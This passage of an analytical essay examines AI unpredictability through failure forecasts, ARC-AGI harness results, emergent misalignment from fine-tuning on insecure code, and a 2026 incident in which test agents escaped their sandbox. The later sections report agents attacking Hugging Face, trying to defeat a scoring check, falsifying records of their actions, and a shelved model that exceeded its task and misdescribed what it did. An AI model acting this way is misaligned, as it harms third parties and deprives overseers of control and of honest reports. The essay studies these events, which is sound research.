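where σ² measures how jagged the curve is. The error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of a wide gap. Wide gaps also catch more of the tasks. If one gap is 1 unit wide and another is 9, the average width is 5, but nine tenths of randomly chosen tasks fall in the wide one. Users therefore meet more errors than the average gap suggests. A better system knows more points, which reduces the average error but still leaves some gaps much wider than others.

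A user who knows only a system's average quality has to use it for every task or not at all. Knowing where its errors are large lets the user rely on it selectively, and they may benefit even if its average quality is too low to justify using it for everything.

Suppose that each correct answer saves a firm $10 and each wrong one costs it $40. With a success rate of p, the firm gains on average

10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

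dollars per task, which is positive only if p is above 80%. The system succeeds on 95% of half the firm's tasks and 55% of the other half, so its average is 75%. A firm that knows only the average would lose $2.50 a task and should do the work by hand. A firm that can tell the halves apart uses the system on the better half, gains $7.50 on each of those tasks and averages $3.75 over all its tasks. To give the uninformed firm the same gain, the developer would have to raise the average success rate from 75% to 87.5%.

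The firm can gain from imperfect information. If it sorts 80% of tasks into the correct half, the system succeeds on 87% of the tasks it receives, and the firm gains $1.75 per task overall. The firm gains nothing if it sorts fewer than 62.5% of tasks correctly.

Knowing which tasks a system does well is much less useful when mistakes are very expensive. If a wrong answer costs $1,000 instead of $40, the firm needs a success rate above 99%, and even the better half of its tasks is unprofitable. Forecasts based on the demand ratings put GPT-4o's chance of success above 90% on 5,615 of the 16,108 familiar questions. If these forecasts averaged about 95% and were accurate, GPT-4o still got around 280 of those 5,615 questions wrong.

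Good calibration can also hide a group of tasks on which the system always fails. Suppose the forecast gives a 95% chance of success for each of 10,000 tasks, and the system succeeds on 9,500. The calibration error is zero, but the 500 failures might include all 100 requests to transfer money abroad. The forecast for those requests is wrong by 95 percentage points, and those failures may cost more than all the others combined. To detect this, the firm would need to check the forecasts separately for tasks on which failure is expensive.

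### How much of the surprise came from the observer?

The table compares the average Brier penalty of a forecaster who knows only a model's average success rate with that of one who has the demand ratings. The difference is a rough measure of how much the ratings improved the forecasts. The second penalty is an estimate based on the published number of forecasts in each tenth of the probability scale, assuming that every forecast is accurate and lies in the middle of its tenth.

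| Model | Average success | Penalty, average only | Penalty, demand ratings | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.24 | 0.18 | About a quarter |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.20 | 0.13 | More than a third |
| o1 | 84% | 0.13 | 0.10 | About a fifth |

The models are the same in both forecasts, so a lack of general intelligence cannot explain all of the first penalty. Part of it came from the observer's poor description of the questions. These figures are for familiar tasks, and the reduction would be smaller on new benchmarks, where the forecasts were worse.

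The forecaster also learned from examples, and it too has difficulty with distribution shift. Zhou and colleagues think its forecasts for new benchmarks could become as good as those for familiar tasks if the training questions covered more combinations of demands. This prediction is still unconfirmed, but it is plausible because many benchmarks combine demands that the others do not.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a few measures are usually enough to describe a person's abilities, because most human abilities rise and fall together. An employer can know roughly what a new colleague can do without 19 ratings and thousands of test results. Someone who blames missing general intelligence could argue that a model needs a special forecaster because its abilities are uneven. But a forecaster that used only six of the 19 ratings lost just 0.01 to 0.03 in discrimination, so a fairly short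 description may be enough for models too. The argument gives better support for the claim that models have uneven abilities than for the claim that this unevenness explains every remaining surprise.

Predictability did not rise steadily with capability across individual models either. GPT-4o's successes were the easiest to tell from its failures, with a discrimination of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and smaller models were less predictable. But in the version with six numbers, discrimination was lower for the more capable o1 than for GPT-4o, at 0.82 versus 0.86 on familiar tasks and 0.74 versus 0.81 on new benchmarks. GPT-4o may have been easier to predict partly because it had also rated the questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because it was also the most predictable model under the two rival methods. Removing questions on which graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answers may have helped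 too.

Zhou and colleagues point out that the benchmarks contain few questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models. When a model's abilities exceed nearly all the rated demands, the ratings can explain few of its failures, and the rest must have other causes. For o1, one cause may be sampling, since it ran at a temperature of 1, while GPT-4o ran at zero.

Brittleness is another limit of these forecasts. Two wordings of a question normally receive the same ratings, so the forecasts can't anticipate that a model will answer only one of them correctly. One of the 18 scales measures how hard it is to identify the relevant information, so a careful rater should give a question a higher level on that scale if it contains a red herring. But the models in Akimitsu's economics exam rated problems with a red herring as slightly easier, if anything, so an automatic rater might miss the feature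 that causes the failure.

The evidence is also limited to answering questions in text. The most accurate model in the study was a December 2024 version of o1, set to low reasoning effort, and none of the models worked as an agent. All the demands of an exam question are present before the model starts, but an agent changing a flight may discover at the ninth step that a tool is broken or that the customer left out a passport number. Reading the original request would not reveal either problem. Zhou and colleagues designed the scales so that others can extend them to agents, but agents may need forecasts that change as the task unfolds.

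For written questions, some behaviour that had seemed unpredictable could be predicted from a better description of the task. This is evidence against the claim that a lack of general intelligence explains all such surprises, though that lack may still explain some of the failures that the ratings do not predict.

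## ARC-AGI: whether higher scores for general reasoning bring predictability

ARC-AGI, the series of tests that began with Chollet's puzzles, is the best-known attempt to measure general intelligence separately from the failures that its absence is supposed to explain. The best score by a language model on the newest test rose from under 1% in March 2026 to over 60% in September. If neural networks are unpredictable because they lack general intelligence, models with higher scores should also be more predictable.

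### A puzzle with two examples

The first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

An invented puzzle, easier than most, shows how this works. In the first pair, a three-by-three grid is empty except for a red cell at the left end of the middle row, and afterwards the whole middle row is red. The rule could be to extend the cell to the right, to fill the cell's row, or to colour the middle row. In the second pair, a blue cell sits in the centre of the top row, and afterwards the whole top row is blue. Extending the cell to the right would have left the top left corner empty, and the middle row hasn't changed, so of the three rules only filling the cell's row fits both pairs. The new grid is five by five, with a green cell in the second row and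 a yellow cell in the last. Neither example had a grid this big or two coloured cells, but most people would fill the second row with green and the last with yellow.

Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Language models did badly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. They now solve almost all of both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports respective scores of 98.5% and 95.0% for the company's new model.

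The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, suspects that some of this success comes from practice. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. The test files store colours as numbers, and the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. A high score can therefore reflect familiarity with this kind of puzzle.

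### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one maze-like game, the player has to discover that there are guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The foundation publishes 25 of the games and keeps the other 110 private. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private ones, which are harder than the public games and deliberately different from them.

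The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the number that a typical successful human tester needed on a first try. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a model finishes the first two of five levels at the human pace, needs twice as many actions on the third and gets stuck on the fourth. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%. A model that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions also scores 25%, so an ARC-AGI-3 score is not a success rate.

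The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games also needs qualifying, because ten members of the public tried each game and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the foundation's way of choosing games would itself produce some gap between the average score and 100%.

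### Scores from March to September

The table gives results on the foundation's standard harness, which supplies the same basic software to every model.

| Model | When | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 (revised in April) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score when the test was released. A model could score 0.50% by finishing only the first level of about one game in thirteen, at the human pace. The Opus 5 figure comes from *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, which tested the model at only one reasoning-effort setting because time was short. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning and had seen the model translate the games into algebra.

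ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes something similar in the notes Astra wrote during play, which recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact code. The best models' results are close to all-or-nothing. A model that works out the rules of a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even in games they eventually solved. On a second harness, Astra at its highest effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

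### Thirty-seven points from the harness

On that second harness, Astra's best score was 99.9%. The difference from the standard harness is mostly a matter of memory.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The company found this score hard to reconcile with a model that had completed Pokémon FireRed and solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Its researchers examined the runs and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still received a record of past moves and brief notes, but it had to interpret the game from scratch each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 frames, fewer than the roughly 50 actions people take to complete one level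 of a public game.

OpenAI then kept the reasoning and had the software summarise old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. In September it began publishing both kinds of result. Its "Provider Adapter" harness keeps the reasoning and summarises long histories, much as OpenAI's did. The next table gives Astra's scores on the same 55 private games.

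| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best score is 99.9 with the harness and 62.7 without it, a gap of 37.2 points, but at low effort the gap is more than 80 points. Because the harness's contribution depends on the model's effort setting, the 99.9 can't be divided into 62.7 points from the model and 37.2 from the harness.

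The harness affected predictability too. On the standard harness, Astra's score varied by 45 points across effort settings, and low effort did much worse than none, which few users would have guessed. On the Provider Adapter, the same weights produced scores within about three points of each other. The foundation gives one score for each setting, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of 45 points.

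I don't think this makes the 99.9% score illegitimate. The human testers could remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, but a model can't if its harness deletes that reasoning. OpenAI states that its two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and its products use them for other work. By contrast, a harness built at Duke University with particular games in mind raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. In that case, much of the general reasoning came from the people who wrote the harness.

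Reports of perfect scores with other harnesses are hard to interpret for the same reason. Strands Agents, which makes an agent toolkit, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. That score can't be compared with the official 30.16% because it presumably comes from the public games, since the foundation keeps the rest private.

Any claim of general ability should therefore be about a model together with its harness. A firm that reads about a 99.9% score and then connects the model to software that discards its reasoning may be badly surprised, and the cause would not be a lack of intelligence in the network.

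### OpenAI, ARC Prize and the critics

OpenAI wrote in its launch post that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Its president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people may look back and decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with Astra.

The foundation called the result a major milestone and a step towards generalization, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, said that evidence for calling Astra AGI was still lacking. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect.

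TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is more critical. It points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though those scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which TNW still considers an enormous jump.

Astra's results on other tests are less dramatic. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an index, and in OpenAI's own table Astra scored 61.2 on it and Sol 60.9. Opus 5 scored 63.1, although its score on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 was less than half of Astra's. Astra did worse than Sol on some of the firm's tests, including customer support for a bank and scientific programming. The index also rewards knowledge and specialised practice, so these results don't prove that ARC-AGI-3 fails to measure general reasoning. But if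 Astra's general reasoning had improved eightfold, it should have gained more than 0.3 points on the index.

Practice could explain part of the difference. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train on large numbers of imitation games, as they may have done with the earlier puzzles. OpenAI's assurance that it didn't target the test applies to the harness, not to the training data, which outsiders can't inspect.

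### Did Astra become more predictable?

The reliability tests described earlier did not include the newer models that matter here. GPT-5.5, which scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, was among the newest models that Rabanser and colleagues ran repeatedly and that Akimitsu tested with red herrings. Neither the foundation's results for Astra nor OpenAI's launch post includes tests with reworded questions, irrelevant details or confidence ratings on ordinary tasks.

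OpenAI did publish one result that is relevant to run-to-run variation. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, and OpenAI reports how many tasks Astra and Sol solved in one attempt and within four. The last two rows below follow from those figures if the single-attempt rate is, as it usually is, an average over the same four attempts.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
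|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| SRE-Bench, at least once in four | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Failures per 100 attempts | 44.1 | 12.0 |
| Of these, on tasks it solved at least once | 12.8 | 11.2 |

Astra failed far less often than Sol, but nearly all of the improvement was on tasks that Sol never solved. The number of failures on tasks that a model solves only some of the time hardly changed. A forecaster who knew only the average success rates would find Astra much easier to predict, with a Brier penalty of 0.11 compared with 0.25 for Sol. Also knowing which tasks each model never solves would lower the penalty to about 0.10 for both, assuming each model has the same chance of success on all its remaining tasks. These results come from one benchmark in one field, and the model's developer ran it.

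The evidence on self-knowledge is more favourable. On OpenAI's internal test, Astra hallucinated, or confidently stated falsehoods, at a rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for Sol. Astra's figure needs caution because OpenAI changed it to 2% after publication and then changed it back, and two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the documentation didn't give the number of test items. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent tests by Artificial Analysis also found a fall, from 92% to 51%. Those tests measure roughly how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined, so Astra still guesses wrongly about half the time when it doesn't know.

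Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows a similar improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's higher index score partly to fewer hallucinations. Better general reasoning may help a model identify questions it can't answer correctly, but developers can also train a model to decline to answer more often. We can't tell which happened from a lower hallucination rate alone.

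An earlier rise in ARC scores offers weak evidence that higher scores don't make models more predictable. OpenAI's o1 was among the first language models to make real progress on ARC-AGI-1, yet Zhou and colleagues' forecasts were no better at distinguishing its successes from its failures than they were for GPT-4o.

### A test with the same models

The four models in the first table would be good subjects for an experiment because their ARC-AGI-3 scores range from 0.50% to 62.7%. Researchers could give all four the same new tasks, with the same harness and tools. They would repeat each task at least five times, reword it, add a distracting detail, and ask for the model's confidence before and after each attempt. Half of the tasks should be ordinary office work that looks nothing like a game.

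The researchers would also have to compare the models at similar success rates, for example by giving Astra harder tasks than Opus 4.6 so that each succeeds about 70% of the time. They should choose those tasks by length or rated difficulty, because choosing them by the results of the same runs would bias the comparison.

If missing general reasoning causes unpredictability, Astra should give more uniform results than Opus 4.6 at that success rate, red herrings should lower its score less, and its confidence ratings should be more informative. If it improved on only one of these, the claim would hold only for that kind of unpredictability. If it improved on none, either the claim would be wrong or ARC-AGI-3 would be a poor measure of general reasoning.

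The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose a red herring lowers Opus 4.6's score by 12 points and Astra's by six, and changes the result on a quarter of the problems for each model. With 100 problems, the standard error of the difference between the two drops would be about seven points, too large to tell them apart. With 1,000 problems, it would be about two.

Even a clear result would leave some doubt about the cause, since newer models differ from older ones in much more than general reasoning. Comparing Astra's results under different settings would be a partial check, because its scores range from 17.5% to 99.9% across two harnesses and six levels of effort with the same weights. If its results on long office tasks became steadier on the Provider Adapter, better memory would be enough to explain this. Developers could run a better check by testing copies of one model saved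 at different stages of training.

The figures for Sol and Astra support part of the claim, because the model with the higher ARC-AGI-3 score failed less often and made fewer confident false statements. They don't support the prediction that run-to-run variation would also shrink.

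## Unexpected behaviour that comes from broader learning and greater capability

In most of the cases so far, a network failed to apply a skill to something slightly unfamiliar. Networks can also surprise people by applying a lesson much more widely than anyone intended, or by being capable enough to do something nobody had prepared for. A lack of general intelligence does not easily explain these surprises, since they seem to come from broad learning and strong abilities.

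### Insecure code and harmful advice

Developers often adapt a finished language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on examples of programming requests answered with insecure code. They first reported the results in 2025 and published them in *Nature* in January 2026.

GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning but, as expected, did so more than 80% of the time afterwards, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026). Unexpectedly, the fine-tuned model also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it answered that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent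 misalignment. The 20% applies to a particular set of questions and is not an estimate for everyday use.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the data presented it as educational. Flawed code alone can't explain the effect, because in the educational version the model learned to write such code without becoming hostile elsewhere.

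A rough calculation shows why the framing could matter so much. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of the people whose writing a network learned from were malicious, and that malicious people put a security flaw in 80% of their answers while everyone else does so in 2%. One flawed answer raises the probability that its author is malicious from 1% to 29%, and a second from the same author raises it to 94%. But if a teacher had asked for the flaw as an example, honest and malicious authors would both have supplied it, so the flaw wouldn't change the probability. A network doesn't carry out this calculation, but it does learn from text by people with many different motives, so it could pick up a similar association.

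### Why the lesson spread

Emergent misalignment doesn't depend on code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments that produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, whereas a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse a directly harmful request while giving hostile answers to open-ended questions.

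A very small change to the weights is enough. In one experiment, researchers left the original weights alone and trained a single add-on of the form

W′ = W + b·aᵀ

where W is a table of weights and a and b are lists of numbers. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights, but the add-on has only 10,000 numbers to adjust. For every input, it pushes the result along the same direction b, by an amount that depends on a. Such an add-on has little room for separate lessons about medicine, politics and philosophy. It more plausibly strengthens a tendency that the model already had.

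The leading explanation is that the broad lesson is easier to learn than the narrow one. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a second-hand summary of later research, reports that different training runs produced the same internal representation of general misalignment. This broad solution had lower training error than a narrow one and was more robust to small disturbances.

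Researchers have looked for the narrow solution by penalising changes in the model's other answers. In simplified form, they minimise

L = L_task + β × D

where L_task is the error on the harmful examples, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new models' answers on other subjects, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the broad solution has a task error of 0.50 and a divergence of 0.2, while the narrow one has a task error of 0.55 and no divergence. Without the penalty, training favours the broad solution. With β above 0.25, it favours the narrow one. The model can therefore represent the narrow lesson, but nothing in ordinary fine-tuning gives it a reason to prefer that lesson.

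*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training rather than teaching it a broad lesson. But fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause broad misalignment, so fine-tuning on code does not by itself erode safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before any safety training. The average and spread of their alignment scores usually differed, which is evidence against simple erosion, although there were possible signs that the two sets of scores rose and fell together. Erosion and broader learning may both contribute.

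### How well people foresaw it

Intelligibberish reports that, in a preregistered survey, AI safety experts failed to predict the result. Without the experts' odds, we can't tell how much it surprised them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, also called the breadth of the effect surprising.

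A better-informed observer might have predicted more of the misalignment. Before the narrow fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded the numbers inside the original models as they processed each test question. These numbers helped to predict how well aligned the answer to that question would be after the fine-tuning. The misalignment varies across questions, and at least some of the variation follows a pattern that an observer with access to the network can find. As with Zhou and colleagues' difficulty ratings, some of the unpredictability came from what the observer didn't know.

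This failure runs in the opposite direction from that of Marcus's 1997 network. That network was trained only on even numbers and learned a rule too narrow to cover odd ones, whereas Betley and colleagues' models were fine-tuned only on code and learned something that also covered philosophy. In both cases the examples fitted more than one rule, and the models learned one that people had not intended. In the ARC puzzle with the coloured rows, a second example excluded the wrong rules, but the insecure code included no example of how to answer a question about philosophy.

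### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a practice target through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It expected each agent to work alone in a sealed environment without open internet access.

Instead, agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant to supply software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents reached the internet and found passwords and access keys that people had exposed there. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and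 gained access to parts of its systems. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until July 19.

About 95% of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as similar in scale to Sol, so size alone doesn't explain its large role in the attack. METR calls the research model highly persistent.

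Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that set. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. In their written reasoning, the agents began to consider ways to get a passing score without a real solution.

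METR had software classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
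| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's report puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions, but METR thinks they mainly wanted information about the scoring program. The agents had already worked out how to generate the data that served as proof. They believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, an idea they took from the published ExploitGym paper. They spent much of their effort trying to defeat this check, but OpenAI had never switched it on, and submitting the data would have been enough for a perfect score.

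Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. METR's later findings contradict this. In the transcripts it examined, agents often wrote that the activity was outside their task, and they rarely stopped. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small trials. Their stated aim was to fool the scoring program, and they seldom mentioned hiding anything from people.

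METR admits a weakness in these findings. Its three investigators had six days to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They did not have time to check the classifications in the table closely. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of why an agent acted as it did.

### Where the behaviour came from

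OpenAI traces the message board to its training, which teaches models to divide up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents in training began to use improvised channels when the tool was unavailable, and training reinforced this. OpenAI believes this began as generalisation from the official tool. It resembles emergent misalignment, because behaviour that was useful in one setting appeared in another where nobody wanted it.

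Training also rewarded workarounds. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found an unintended way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive score. Such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the research model. In the July test, agents given more reasoning time were also more likely to join the message board.

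The agents' concern for one another was harder to foresee. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but might give the others useful information. Someone who expected each agent only to maximise its own score would not have predicted this. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, which is very unlike the scattered mistakes that high error-incoherence would suggest.

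OpenAI could have foreseen much of the rest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. In May, agents in training left notes asking for missing files, and by May 26 an internal team had seen the notes and forbidden internet access. On June 27, an alert led staff to the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents overloaded the server on July 4. OpenAI wiped it, fixed the faults it had found and resumed testing on July 7.

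When testing resumed, a forecaster with all this information could have thought it very likely that agents would communicate without permission again, though she might not have named Hugging Face as the victim. This was likely partly because there were so many agents. Suppose 20,000 agents each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting a message board. On average four would do so, and the chance of at least one doing so is 98%. One board was enough, because every agent that found it could use what the others had discovered.

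### Persistence and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model went beyond its authorised task without checking with the user or inaccurately described what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not name.

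According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said that the model was also less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against unauthorised behaviour. A more persistent agent can do something unauthorised on more tasks even if it is no more inclined to break rules at any one step. For example, if an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something unauthorised at each step, it will do so on about 2% of tasks if it gives up after 20 steps, and on about 39% if it continues for 500.

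Mint also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Astra had far outscored Sol on ARC-AGI-3, so doing better on that test of general reasoning did not make it more restrained. On September 20, an OpenAI model other than the one behind the July incident reached a public chatbot from a training environment that should have been offline. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

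The shelving also shows successful prediction, since OpenAI found the behaviour in tests and could expect users to encounter it too. But OpenAI published few details, so outsiders can't tell how often the model went beyond its task or whether it differed much from its predecessor.

### Predictable victories and unpredictable moves

According to an older argument, very capable systems are unavoidably somewhat unpredictable. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described this as a problem for novelists, who cannot write the thoughts of a character more intelligent than they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued in 2008 that this unpredictability differs from a random number generator's, because an observer who can't foresee an intelligent system's actions may still foresee the result.

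Chess is the usual example. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that someone who could predict every move of a top chess program could beat it. She could play as well as the program by making the move it would choose in her position. So if the program is the better player, she can't predict all its moves, though she may predict most of them. If she had a 90% chance of being right about each of 40 moves, she would predict the whole game correctly only 1.5% of the time, but she could be almost certain who would win.

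Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned this into a general proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of an intelligent system, even when we know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person.
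2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence, so the supposition is false.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof unchanged. Even if every step is sound, the proof shows only that there is at least one decision a person can't predict. It doesn't show how many such decisions there are or whether any of them matters. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance and often predict the overall outcome.

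The step from predicting decisions to making them also needs conditions that the proof leaves out. The person must make the prediction in time to act on it, and without help from the machine. A person who predicts a network's output by running a copy of it doesn't become as smart as the network. The person and the copy together are as smart as the network, but if we count them together, the proof excludes only unaided prediction, and companies can use computers to make forecasts.

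Yampolskiy also suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the observer and the system. This can't be right in general, because a die has no intelligence and is still hard to predict. A program that finds the shortest route between two towns becomes easier to predict as it improves, because anyone with a map and enough time can find the same route.

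The proof does not apply directly to systems that are better than people at some things and worse at others, which includes every system in the earlier sections. If "smart" is replaced with "good at Go", the proof implies that a weaker player can't predict every move KataGo makes. But Pelrine beat KataGo by relying on it to leave its ring undefended. He could predict the moves that mattered because they were bad. A system can also be unpredictable without being smarter than people. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from the website Arbital about an AI that is less competent than people overall but searches among strategies that people find hard to follow.

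The idea that results are easier to foresee than actions applies less well outside chess, where a program has one goal and can only make moves on the board. In July, a forecaster who knew that many ExploitGym tasks were impossible could have correctly predicted that no agent would solve them as instructed, but still not have foreseen the break-in. Forecasts of success don't cover side effects, and a more capable agent can cause more of these because it has more ways to act.

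### Do these cases show a lack of judgement?

People who blame missing general intelligence can reasonably reply that a sensible employee with an impossible task would tell her manager, not break into another company. Nor would she become cruel because someone once paid her to write careless code. On this view, knowing how far a lesson applies is part of general intelligence, so a model that applies a lesson too widely lacks the same ability as one that applies it too narrowly.

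Some details of the July incident support this. During the break-in, one agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, although METR thinks it likely that this agent also took part in the break-in, which was far more serious. METR found similar lapses in its own analysis agents. One failed to say plainly that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's files. A second reviewer suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change.

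But many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, so they knew this, and it had little effect on what they did. Intelligent people also cheat when they have a strong incentive and their colleagues are cheating, and we usually blame their motives, not their reasoning. If general intelligence includes good motives, every misdeed shows a lack of it, and the explanation is true by definition.

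Experiments could distinguish between the two explanations. Developers could train two copies of a model with equal general ability, rewarding one for workarounds and the other for reporting that a task is impossible. If only the first copy broke out of its test environment, the rewards would be the better explanation. If both did, and more capable models with the same training did so less often, a lack of judgement would be more plausible. For emergent misalignment, researchers could fine-tune weaker and stronger models on the same insecure code and see whether the stronger ones misbehaved only when writing code. These experiments would need many runs, because it takes about 3,000 runs without a break-out to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand.

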